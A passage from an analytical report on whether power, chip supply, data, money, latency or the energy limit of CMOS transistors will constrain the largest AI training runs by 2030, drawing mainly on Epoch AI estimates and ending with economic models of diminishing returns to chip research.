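| Four times as efficient, FP8 | 2.4×10^29 FLOP |
| At the central CMOS ceiling, FP16 | 6.3×10^30 FLOP |

With the expected eightfold gain, fourfold from better chips and twofold from the number format, the campus reaches Epoch AI's 2×10^29 FLOP.

 Only the factor of four counts against the 207-fold headroom of CMOS, so the 2030 run leaves a factor of about 50.

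Even the more pessimistic estimate of the headroom, 40-fold, is ten times what the run needs. The run would come close to the limit only if memory didn't improve at all. In that case, the total gain at full memory traffic could be limited to about fivefold.

### Later forecasts

Google DeepMind commissioned Epoch AI's follow-up, *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025. *AI in 2030* extrapolates the growth in training compute, now estimated at 4 to 5 times a year, and forecasts runs 1,000 times larger than the largest of 2025. The highest published estimate for a 2025 model is about 5×10^26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4, so the forecast implies about 5×10^29 FLOP, two and a half times the earlier figure. A 216-day run of that size would need about 14 gigawatts, assuming the same eightfold gain from chips and FP8. Epoch AI estimates that the necessary cluster would cost around $200 billion.

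The upper end of that growth range looks hard to sustain, because one company would need about half of the world's AI computing capacity for a single run by 2030. According to Epoch AI, the largest run in 2025 used about 2.5% of installed capacity, which was growing 2.3-fold a year. If capacity kept growing at that rate and runs became 20% longer each year, five years of fourfold annual growth in training compute would raise the share to about 16%, and fivefold annual growth would raise it to about 49%. A single company might manage the 16% share.

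In August 2025, Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation for the electricity industry, published a joint forecast. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) concludes, according to Epoch AI's summary, that the largest training runs of 2030 will probably draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. The 2024 estimate of 6 gigawatts is toward the low end of this range. Run length alone could explain much of the spread, because a run of 2×10^29 FLOP would draw about 4 gigawatts if it lasted 300 days and about 12 gigawatts if it lasted 100.

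In their joint forecast, EPRI and Epoch AI also estimate that US AI facilities needed 5 gigawatts of power in 2025 and could need more than 50 by 2030, S&P Global reports. Latitude Media notes their caveat that rising costs, or efficiency gains like those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, could slow the growth of training runs, though they thought it premature to predict such a change.

### The data centres of 2026

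As of late November 2026, the largest AI data centre was Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The next table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the five largest sites. "IT power" is the power available to the computing equipment, excluding cooling. The H100-equivalents are based on FP8 speed.

| Site | Owner | IT power | H100-equivalents | IT watts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
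| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 845 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1,268 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 809 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 | 878 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 | 827 |

Computing capacity depends on the choice of chip as well as on power, as the last column shows. New Carlisle has more power than Abilene but about a fifth less computing capacity.

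Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that a 2030 training run of 2×10^29 FLOP would need 16 million H100-equivalents working for six months in FP8 at 40% utilisation, which it rounded up to almost 20 million. That is close to the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 has less than a tenth of what the run would need. If SpaceXAI gave the whole site to one run for six months, the run would reach about 1.8×10^28 FLOP.

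Sites are growing quickly, though. Since August 2024, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, or 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI finds that the record for IT power has doubled every ten months, or 2.3-fold a year. The ratio of these growth rates implies that computing capacity per watt rose about 43% a year, close to the 40% Epoch AI reports for leading chips.

The seven-month figure comes from only ten data points. An earlier study, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), found that the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months. Growth may have sped up since, but the difference could also be noise. When Epoch AI randomly varied its data to reflect the errors in its estimates, most of the resulting growth rates were between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year.

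Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Meta's Hyperion campus should then reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, about 30% below the trend line for that date. If the largest site's capacity grew from there by a factor of 3.3 a year, it would reach 16 to 20 million H100-equivalents in the first half of 2029, or around the end of 2029 if it grew by a factor of 2.3 a year. Either date leaves time for a six-month run before the end of 2030.

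The projected computing capacity would need about twice the IT power planned for the largest campus now under construction. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the planned final size of each site, and the largest is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, at 2,263 megawatts of IT power in 2028. Hyperion's 1,632 megawatts works out to about 440 watts per H100-equivalent, roughly half of what Colossus 2 needs. If efficiency improved by another 28% a year until 2030, 16 to 20 million H100-equivalents would need 4.3 to 5.4 gigawatts, not counting cooling.

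A developer could instead link several campuses. Epoch AI projects that OpenAI's US Stargate sites will exceed 9 gigawatts in total by 2029, which would be enough for the run if OpenAI used most of that power for it.

Epoch AI's 2024 forecast for power efficiency has held up well so far. Colossus 1, an older xAI site, had 278 megawatts and 200,000 H100-equivalents in February 2025, or 1,390 watts each. Colossus 2 needs 1.64 times less power per H100-equivalent, which matches two years of 28% annual growth in efficiency. Hyperion, if built as planned, would need 3.2 times less than Colossus 1, which is most of the fourfold gain predicted for 2030. Part of the gain probably comes from the one-time shift from FP16 to FP8 in chips like Rubin.

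Projections for unfinished sites can change a lot. In October 2026, Epoch AI lowered its projection for a campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, from 3.67 million H100-equivalents to 2.25 million, according to its *AI data centers updates*. It had replaced some of the Rubin chips in its estimate with older B300s. Epoch AI expects even its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only about 80% of the time. Epoch AI also made both the forecast and these measurements, so the measurements aren't an independent check on the forecast.

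### How large are the runs themselves?

Data centres show what a developer could do, not what it has done. Developers of closed models rarely publish their training compute, and no reliable figures exist for the leading models of 2026. *Power & grid demand*, a dashboard that uses Epoch AI's data, lists these estimates for some earlier models:

| Model | Developer | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
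| Grok 4 | xAI | 5×10^26 FLOP |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 4×10^26 FLOP |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 3×10^26 FLOP |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 6×10^25 FLOP |

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used about three times as much training compute as the 2024 forecast implied for that date. From then, the largest training runs would have to grow 3-fold a year to reach 2×10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030. If no one has done a larger run since, they would have to grow about 4.3-fold a year from late 2026, slightly faster than the trend Epoch AI extrapolated in 2024.

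OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with about a sixth of the compute it used for GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 came later and was the better model. A developer can therefore improve its models for a while without a larger training run. Epoch AI still estimates that training compute has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, but an average over that many years wouldn't clearly show a recent slowdown.

The largest known training run also draws much less power than the sites can supply. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* uses Epoch AI's model database to track the largest known run, which drew a little over 100 megawatts as of August 2026. Steady growth from Llama's 27 megawatts to 6 gigawatts in 2030 would have put the largest run at about 160 megawatts by then. Either the largest runs are somewhat behind that pace, or developers have carried out larger ones without publishing enough to estimate their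 power draw.

The largest possible run is hard to estimate partly because it is unclear what counts as a run. Developers now put a lot of compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and software scores the attempts and adjusts the model's parameters. Much of that compute goes into producing the attempts, which chips in different places can do with little communication. This makes power scattered over several sites easier to use, so the size of the largest single cluster is a poor guide to the size of the largest run.

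Running finished models takes up chips that could be used for training. In the 2024 forecast, Epoch AI assumed that a company would use 80% of its compute for training, because it expected a developer to use about as much compute to run this year's models as to train them. If training compute then grew fourfold, running this year's models would take only a quarter as much compute as training next year's. But a May 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* found that demand for model output was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. If a company used only 40% of its compute for training, its largest run would be half the size it would be at 80%.

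Budgets have grown fast enough to offset some of this. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is growing about 4-fold a year, compared with 3-fold for OpenAI. A developer with that budget might be able to afford a much larger training run but still decide that the chips are better used to serve customers.

### Is US power a bottleneck?

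The case for a power bottleneck rests mostly on grid delays. Epoch AI reported in 2024 that a new US transmission line typically takes about ten years, that new power plants had recently waited five years on average for a connection, and that transformers can take two years to arrive. Buying power directly from an existing plant can also lead to disputes. Two utilities challenged Amazon's 960-megawatt nuclear contract because they thought it would let Amazon avoid its share of grid costs, and they wanted to limit the purchase to 300 megawatts.

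In December 2025, Anson Ho, lead author on the CMOS paper, and three colleagues at Epoch AI argued that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Epoch AI's earlier cost figures support this. A gas plant costs about $900 per kilowatt to build, or $2,500 with carbon capture. An H100 costs about $30,000 and needs 1.7 kilowatts in total, so its share of the plant costs $1,500 to $4,000. Electricity for nine months adds about $2,000. At the upper end, power adds only about 20% to the price of the GPU.

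Epoch AI expected this to rise to 40% by 2030, because a dollar would buy eight times as much computing while the energy needed per operation would fall only fourfold. Each dollar spent on GPUs would then require twice as much power. That is a large bill, but a developer willing to spend $200 billion on a cluster would probably pay it.

The United States has added this much capacity before, with a net 250 gigawatts of gas power built between 2000 and 2010, or 25 gigawatts a year. A 6-gigawatt training run would use the equivalent of about 1.3% of the country's average electricity generation in 2023. National supply is therefore unlikely to prevent a single run, though finding 6 gigawatts in one place is much harder.

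Power capacity for AI has grown faster since 2024 than Epoch AI's cautious assumptions implied. Epoch AI had estimated that US data centres would have about 30 gigawatts for AI in 2030. It estimates that AI data centres worldwide already had about that much by the end of 2025, based on chip sales and assuming that buyers had installed the chips. The sites that Epoch AI tracks individually, most of them in the United States, had 20.4 gigawatts by late November 2026, including cooling.

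EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) projects that data centres will use 9 to 17% of US electricity by 2030, up from 4 to 5% now. This projection is 60% higher than in EPRI's previous scenarios. EPRI expects most of the additional supply to come from natural gas.

Developers' plans suggest that the grid is an obstacle, but one they can get around. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) finds that the largest proposals are for multi-gigawatt AI campuses that would build and operate their own off-grid power supply. Few companies would take on that work if a utility could connect them quickly. But some of these proposals will fail or shrink.

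The two sides disagree more about how soon enough power can be built than about whether it can be. Gigawatt-scale data centres take about 2.1 years to build, according to Epoch AI, and a 5-gigawatt campus would probably take longer. To start a run in early 2030, a developer would have to begin construction by the end of 2027 and order generators and transformers before that.

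## Which limits bind before the energy limit of CMOS?

A developer with enough electricity still needs chips, fast links between them, training data and money. These don't become easier to get just because transistors are far from their physical limit. Epoch AI forecasts a training run of 2×10^29 FLOP in 2030. That run would leave most of the possible gains in CMOS efficiency unused, but a shortage of memory chips could still prevent it.

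### What goes into an AI chip

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks the three components in shortest supply. TSMC prints the processors on silicon discs called logic wafers. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that hold a model's numbers and feed them to the processor. TSMC then joins the two using chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS) packaging, which sets the processor and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections between them.

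Chipmakers also need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to print the finest patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them (International Business Times Australia, *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030*, 2026).

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS and HBM supply by value in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. Phones, PCs and networking equipment used much of the rest of the logic, so AI chip designers could get more by outbidding the makers of those products. AI chips already used nearly all of the HBM and CoWoS, so more of either had to come from new production lines.

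### The 2024 projection and the shortages of 2026

In its 2024 forecast, Epoch AI expected GPU production to grow by 30 to 100% a year through 2030, limited by packaging and memory. It assumed that the developer with the most chips would use about 26% of the world's stock for its largest run. The median estimate for that share was 100 million H100-equivalents, enough for 9×10^29 FLOP, with a range of 20 to 400 million, or 10^29 to 5×10^30 FLOP. If TSMC devoted all its 5-nanometre and newer production to GPUs, the limit would rise to between 10^30 and 2×10^31 FLOP.

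Packaging capacity seems to have grown faster than TSMC planned. In 2024 the company intended to expand CoWoS capacity by 60% a year, from about 35,000 wafers a month at the end of that year to 90,000 at the end of 2026. INDmoney's *TSMC's Monopoly Isn't Chips; It's the Glue Holding AI Together* (2026), a post from an investment app, puts the target for the end of 2026 at 125,000 to 130,000. That would mean growth of about 90% a year, near the top of Epoch AI's range, but the post isn't a strong source.

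Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reported in September that TSMC was still short of capacity for packaging and for its two most advanced logic processes. Hourly GPU rental prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

Memory became the component in shortest supply in 2025, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Each new chip needs more memory. Nvidia's B300, for example, carries 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200. By the end of 2025, high-bandwidth memory made up about two-thirds of the component cost of an AI chip, up from half at the start of 2024. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the lithography machines.

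US designers also got some extra memory from a one-time shift in supply. China was a major buyer of HBM until US export controls closed that market at the end of 2024, and the four US companies then bought the memory that would have gone there.

Logic chips will probably get harder to buy as well, because Nvidia's Rubin moves to the 3-nanometre process. TSMC has nearly 25 construction projects under way and has just added another 3-nanometre factory in Taiwan, as 张 reported in *台积电法说会* (2026). That factory won't start volume production until the first half of 2028. TSMC kept its 2026 budget for new plants and equipment at $60 to $64 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

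New chip factories need ASML's machines. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026), ASML sold 17 EUV systems in the third quarter of 2026, at an average of about €240 million each. ASML expects demand to exceed its supply in 2027 and 2028. It had planned to raise capacity by 30% for 2028 and is now looking for ways to raise it further.

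Computing capacity can grow faster than the supply of machines because chips improve and because AI can take wafers from other products, though the second source ends once AI uses every wafer. Suppose wafer output grows 20% a year and each wafer yields 28 to 44% more computing every year (the rates that Epoch AI's 2024 forecast assumed for chip efficiency and chip speed). For new AI capacity to keep growing 2.5-fold a year, AI chips' share of advanced wafers would have to rise from 12% in 2025 to 100% between late 2029 and early 2031. Wafer output could grow faster than 20% a year for a while, since TSMC expects its 2-nanometre capacity to more than double in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026).

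### How many chips could one run have in 2030?

The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's Rubin chips begin.

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled to about 20 million H100-equivalents in 2025, which implies sales of about 13 million that year. The next table shows where two growth rates would lead. The faster one continues the recent trend. The slower one, 1.5-fold a year, is an arbitrary figure for a case in which memory and wafers stay scarce. Both cases assume that the largest run uses 26% of the stock for six months, in FP8 at 40% utilisation.

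| Growth in yearly sales | World stock, end of 2029 | Chips for the largest run | Training compute | IT power for the whole stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 180 million | 47 million | 6×10^29 FLOP | about 50 GW |
| 2.5× | 870 million | 225 million | 3×10^30 FLOP | about 230 GW |

Even the slower case has enough chips for a run of 2×10^29 FLOP. The shortages of 2026 therefore threaten runs in 2027 and 2028 more than those in 2030, when factories now under construction should be working. The faster case looks doubtful because its chips would need over seven times as much power as all AI data centres had at the end of 2025. This assumes about 270 watts per H100-equivalent, the figure planned for Meta's Hyperion campus adjusted for two more years of 28% efficiency growth. Chip sales would probably slow before demand for power rose that far, because buyers couldn't get enough electricity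 to run the chips.

These counts are approximate. Most of the intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two. The counts also depend on the number format used to compare chips, since one Rubin equals four H100s by FP16 speed but almost nine by 8-bit speed.

### Why one run can outgrow the supply, for a while

Training compute has grown 5-fold a year since 2020 (Epoch AI's 90% interval is 4 to 6), twice the growth rate of new capacity. It can keep outgrowing capacity for some years because one run uses only a small part of the world's chips, about 2.5% for the largest run of 2025. A developer can enlarge its next run by using more of its own chips, running them for longer or renting more.

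The leading developers have been doing the last of these on a large scale. OpenAI's data-centre power rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that its computing capacity grew about 4-fold a year. Even so, OpenAI had only 10 to 15% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, which raised Anthropic's share of the world's computing capacity without increasing the total.

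But these growth rates can't continue indefinitely, because the share that one run needs doubles every year. It would pass 100% in a little over five years, or about seven if runs also became 20% longer each year.

The practical limit comes earlier, because no developer will get all the chips, and each will still need some of its own to serve customers. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% of the world's computing capacity and increase theirs 4-fold a year while the total grows 3-fold. They would hold 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, their capacity could grow only about as fast as the world's. Epoch AI doesn't expect a sudden halt, since even constant spending adds chips every year.

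### When chips wait for data

More chips help only if they spend most of their time computing. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* calculates the size of training run at which moving data starts to take longer than the arithmetic. Ege Erdil, who also co-wrote the CMOS estimate, wrote it with David Schneider-Joseph.

Within a chip, multiplying small matrices can leave the arithmetic units waiting for memory. Multiplying two square matrices with d rows takes about 2d³ operations and about 3d² reads and writes, so the chip does about 2d/3 operations for each number it moves. With 4,096 rows, that is about 2,700. An H100 needs about 600 in FP16 to keep its arithmetic units busy, so memory doesn't slow it down at that size. If the developer cuts the work into blocks of 512 rows, the chip does only about 340 operations per number, and its arithmetic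 units sit idle over 40% of the time.

Larger runs force developers to cut the work into smaller blocks. A widely used rule, the Chinchilla scaling law, recommends training on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each parameter. Each token takes about six operations per parameter, so for a model with N parameters:

**Training FLOP = 6 × N × 20N = 120N²**

Ten times as many parameters therefore require 100 times as much computation, and 100 times as many chips to finish in the same time. But in each training step, the chips must process one batch of tokens, combine their results and update the parameters before they can start the next batch. If the batch size stays the same, a step of the larger model contains only ten times as much arithmetic, so each chip does a tenth as much work per step as before.

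The chips also have to exchange results, and how often depends on how the developer divides the work. Chips that take different tokens from the batch need to communicate only once per step. Chips that handle different layers of the model pass their results along a chain. Chips that share a single matrix must synchronise after every one or two multiplications. Large runs combine all three methods. Falcon-180B, for example, was trained on 4,096 GPUs, with the tokens divided 64 ways, the layers 8 ways and the matrices 8 ways.

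Epoch AI reports that, for a three-month run on 2024 hardware, efficiency starts to fall at about 2×10^28 FLOP, or a model of about 15 trillion parameters. Developers can go past this point by using more chips. If utilisation fell from 40% to 20%, a developer could finish the run in the same time with twice as many chips, but would need up to twice the power. Faster chips don't necessarily raise the threshold. The H100's is lower than that of its predecessor, the A100, because its arithmetic speed improved more than its memory and network.

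Batch size is the most questionable assumption. With larger batches, each chip has more to do between exchanges, but beyond a "critical" size the extra tokens hardly improve each update. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the critical size grows with the cube root of the number of parameters. A few days before their paper came out, Zhang and colleagues published experiments in which it grew faster:

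**Batch size = 17.75 × (training tokens)^0.47**

For a 15-trillion-parameter model and 300 trillion tokens, this formula gives a batch of about 110 million tokens. Epoch AI finds that such batches would raise the threshold from 2×10^28 to about 3×10^30 FLOP. Researchers could only have tested the formula on far smaller models, so the true threshold could be anywhere between those two figures.

Longer runs help too. If a run lasts twice as long, a developer needs half as many chips for a given model, and each chip does twice as much work per step. By this rough reasoning, the threshold rises with the square of the run's length. Even with the smaller batches, a 216-day run, as in the 6-gigawatt forecast, could reach about 10^29 FLOP before efficiency fell. Epoch AI's run of 2×10^29 FLOP would then lose some efficiency, but not enough to rule it out.

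### The latency wall

Every exchange of data involves a short delay, called latency, that faster memory and wider network links can't remove. The steps of a training run have to happen one after another, so these delays add up to a minimum time for the whole run, however many chips the developer has.

Epoch AI illustrates this with a model of 120 layers, a batch of 4 million tokens and a delay of 9 microseconds per exchange. Each layer needs at least four exchanges per step, two on the way forward through the model and two on the way back:

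**120 × 4 × 9 microseconds ≈ 4.3 milliseconds per step**

About 1.8 billion such steps fit in three months and process 7×10^15 tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with nearly 400 trillion parameters, using about 2×10^31 FLOP.

A real model of that size would have more layers and use larger batches. Epoch AI thinks these two changes roughly cancel out, but the evidence on how many layers a large model needs is weak. Its 2024 forecast assumed that batches start at 60 million tokens, the rumoured figure for GPT-4, and grow with the model. The forecast also included the slower exchanges between servers, and it put the wall between 3×10^30 and 10^32 FLOP.

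Developers have several ways to ease the latency limit. In some experiments, researchers removed up to half of the middle layers of a trained model with little loss of performance, so future models may need fewer layers. Direct links between all servers would avoid relaying messages through several switches. Meta wrote its own communication software for Llama 3.1 and says it saved tens of microseconds per exchange. Developers can't count on faster hardware, though, because latency has improved more slowly than any other relevant measure since 2017.

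Spreading a run across the country adds little delay. Epoch AI considered data centres on an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre, where each update takes two trips around the loop, or 110 milliseconds. In 300 days the sites could exchange about 240 million updates, enough for 6×10^31 FLOP with batches of 60 million tokens. Bandwidth is a tighter limit. Sending the updates for a 16-trillion-parameter model through a single 51.2-terabit-per-second switch takes about 5 seconds, which would limit the run to 3×10^28 FLOP. A developer would need many such links in parallel, but they would cost little compared with the chips.

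### Training data and money

At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 2×10^29 FLOP needs about 820 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens of unique text, enough for 8×10^28 FLOP if a developer trained on all of it once. If the developer also added images and video, repeated some data and discarded the worst of it, the estimate would range from 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 FLOP.

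Developers can also generate data with existing models, especially in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. In Epoch AI's speculative calculation, generating a full training set this way takes about as much computation as training on it. A developer with a fixed supply of power could then use only about half its compute for training.

Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers can no longer increase their share of the world's AI chips, quadrupling their computing capacity each year would require this spending to more than double annually. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, and Epoch AI thinks such growth would be possible only if AI greatly sped up economic growth. According to a June 2026 analysis listed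 in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the combined capital spending of the largest buyers, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year.

A single company still has more room to increase its spending than the industry as a whole. Epoch AI estimates that a cluster for a 5×10^29 FLOP training run would cost $200 billion. At that price per FLOP, $1 trillion would pay for a run of 2.5×10^30 FLOP, but one company would have to spend as much as the whole industry now spends in a year.

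### Which limit comes first?

Power has the lowest central estimate for 2030, followed by chips. Falling efficiency would bind before either of them if batches had to stay small, and so would data if developers had only web text. The table ranks efficiency and data lower because they depend on training methods, which developers can change faster than they can build power plants or chip factories.

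Where the CMOS limit falls among the other limits depends on how much power a developer has. With chips at the central ceiling, a 5-gigawatt campus could perform about 6×10^30 FLOP in 300 days, which is less than the latency wall allows. Latency would therefore bind before transistor efficiency only if the developer had far more than 5 gigawatts, as the table assumes.

| Limit | Largest run it allows | What would raise it |
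|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 FLOP, centre about 2×10^29 | More sites, new power plants |
| Chip supply | 10^29 to 5×10^30 FLOP, median 9×10^29 | More memory, packaging and wafers |
| Money | 5×10^29 FLOP for $200 billion, 2.5×10^30 for $1 trillion | Cheaper chips, higher AI revenue |
| Falling efficiency | 2×10^28 FLOP with small batches, 3×10^30 with large ones | Larger batches, longer runs |
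| Training data | 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 FLOP | Generated data, at up to twice the compute |
| Latency wall | About 2×10^31 FLOP in three months | Larger batches, fewer layers, longer runs |
| CMOS energy limit | About 10^35 FLOP with a year of the world's energy | A different kind of switch |

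## What are diminishing returns to hardware research, and how strong are they?

Progress in chips could slow long before they reach the energy limit of CMOS, even if chipmakers spend more on research every year. There are two possible causes. Ideas may get harder to find, in which case chipmakers can keep improvement steady by paying for ever more researchers. A physical ceiling may also be near, in which case improvement will slow however much they spend.

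### The research equation

Economists often describe research with an equation for the rate of improvement:

**Growth of efficiency = θ × effort^λ × efficiency^−β**

"Efficiency" can be any measure of how good chips are, such as FLOP/J or transistors per chip, and "effort" is the amount of research companies do each year. The constant θ only sets the scale.

The exponent λ measures how much faster progress gets when companies do more research at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate of chip efficiency. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by only 41%, perhaps because teams duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder research gets as chips improve. If β is 0.2, the same effort produces 13% less growth after each doubling of efficiency.

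Growth stays steady only if the changes in effort and efficiency cancel out. When efficiency doubles, efficiency^−β falls by a factor of 2^β, so effort^λ must rise by the same factor, which takes β/λ doublings of effort. Each doubling of effort therefore supports λ/β doublings of efficiency:

**Steady growth of efficiency = (λ/β) × growth of effort**

The ratio λ/β is the long-run return to research. Suppose chipmakers want efficiency to keep doubling every two years for a decade, a 32-fold gain:

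| Long-run returns (λ/β) | Effort must double every | Increase in effort over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 years | 2 times |
| 2 | 4 years | 5.7 times |
| 1 | 2 years | 32 times |

If effort stops growing, progress slows but doesn't stop. With λ = 1, β = 0.2 and chips that initially double in efficiency every two years (35% a year, compounded continuously), constant effort would raise efficiency to (1 + 0.2 × 0.35 × t)^5 times its starting level after t years. Chips would improve 3.4-fold in four years instead of 4-fold, and 14-fold in ten years instead of 32-fold.

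Different values of λ and β can give the same long-run returns, λ/β, but different short-run effects. For example, λ/β is 5 both when λ = 1 and β = 0.2 and when λ = 0.4 and β = 0.08. A sudden doubling of research budgets would immediately double the growth rate in the first case, but raise it by only 32% in the second. So even a good estimate of λ/β wouldn't show how much a boom in research spending could speed up chips within a few years.

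### Adding a ceiling

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, multiplies the growth rate by a term that falls from 1 at the starting point to 0 at the ceiling:

**Ceiling term = (log ceiling − log efficiency) / (log ceiling − log starting efficiency)**

*GATE* uses this formula for computing per dollar, but it works equally well for FLOP/J. A simpler term, 1 − efficiency/ceiling, produces an ordinary S-shaped curve. The next table compares the two for a ceiling of 207 times the H100's efficiency. It assumes research effort grows just fast enough that efficiency would rise 28% a year if there were no ceiling.

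| Share of the ceiling reached | Yearly growth, *GATE*'s term | Yearly growth, simpler term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (H100) | 28% | 28% |
| 10% | 11% | 25% |
| 50% | 3.3% | 13% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 2.5% |

For example, *GATE*'s term is log 10 / log 207, or 0.43, when chips are at 10% of the ceiling. This term slows progress from the first improvement, while the simpler term hardly slows it until chips are well past 10%. Under either term, a chip at 90% of the ceiling can improve by only another 11%, however many researchers work on it.

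Both terms are modelling choices rather than curves fitted to historical chip data, and which one is used affects forecasts for 2030. From 2022 to 2030, efficiency would grow by a factor of 7.2 with no ceiling, 7.0 with the simpler term and 5.2 with *GATE*'s.

Progress so far can't show which formula is right. By 2026, *GATE*'s term gives a 2.5-fold gain, and a formula with no ceiling gives 2.7-fold. The actual gain from the H100 to Rubin was 1.2- to 1.6-fold in FP16 and 2.7- to 3.4-fold in FP8, so the choice of number format makes a far larger difference than the choice of formula.

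### Eighteen times as many researchers

The best-known estimate of returns to chip research comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which found that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) explain the method in a working paper with the same title. They collected the research budgets of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment worldwide. Some of these companies, such as IBM and Samsung, also did a lot of unrelated research, so the economists used the share of each company's patents that concerned semiconductors to estimate how much of its budget to count.

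They then divided total spending by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree to get the number of "effective researchers" the money could have hired. As the OECD notes, this isn't a headcount, because research budgets also pay for equipment and materials.

Bloom and colleagues measured output by the number of transistors on a processor, which they assumed doubled every two years throughout. They defined research productivity as the growth produced per effective researcher. Because they held the growth rate constant, research productivity fell by the same factor that effort rose. Effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or 6.8% a year, so research productivity halved about every ten years.

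Setting λ to 1 gives β = 6.8/35, or about 0.2, and long-run returns of about 5. A lower λ would lower β in proportion and leave the returns unchanged.

Returns of 5 are high. Bloom and colleagues estimate β at 3.4 for the US economy as a whole, which means returns of only 0.3. Research productivity fell faster in semiconductors than in the wider economy (6.8% a year compared with 5.3%), but chips also improved enormously over those decades, while productivity in the wider economy grew slowly. Each proportional improvement in chips made the next one only slightly harder, and research productivity fell so much because there were so many improvements.

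The estimate depends on which spending counts as chip research. The working paper includes several versions, and dividing the 35% growth rate by the growth of effort gives the returns for each:

| Research spending counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Long-run returns |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18× | 5.1 |
| Narrow: only the semiconductor share of every firm's research | 8× | 7.2 |
| Narrow, with less weight on conglomerates and memory makers | 11× | 6.2 |
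| Broad, with less weight on conglomerates and memory makers | 26× | 4.6 |
| Intel only, narrow | 347× | 2.5 |

The figure for Intel is misleading. In 1971 Intel was a young company with 0.4% of the industry's research spending, so most of the 347-fold rise reflects Intel's own growth. Without the Intel figure, the returns lie between 4.6 and 7.2. Leaving out forgotten companies from the 1970s could also exaggerate the growth in research effort, though by less. Bloom and colleagues tried to limit this by including firms such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor.

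### What counts as an idea?

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object that the conclusion depends on how the economists define an idea. Research productivity fell 18-fold if every idea raises the number of transistors on a chip by a fixed percentage. But if every idea adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold, because the number added to a chip each year was over a million times larger in 2014 than in 1971. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* similarly calls exponential growth an odd baseline for judging whether anything has become harder.

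This is a fair criticism of the paper's title, but it has little bearing on training runs. A developer with a fixed supply of power can double the size of a run only when FLOP/J doubles, so the relevant measure is proportional growth. The ratio λ/β compares two growth rates and doesn't depend on how an idea is defined.

### Is the number of transistors the right output?

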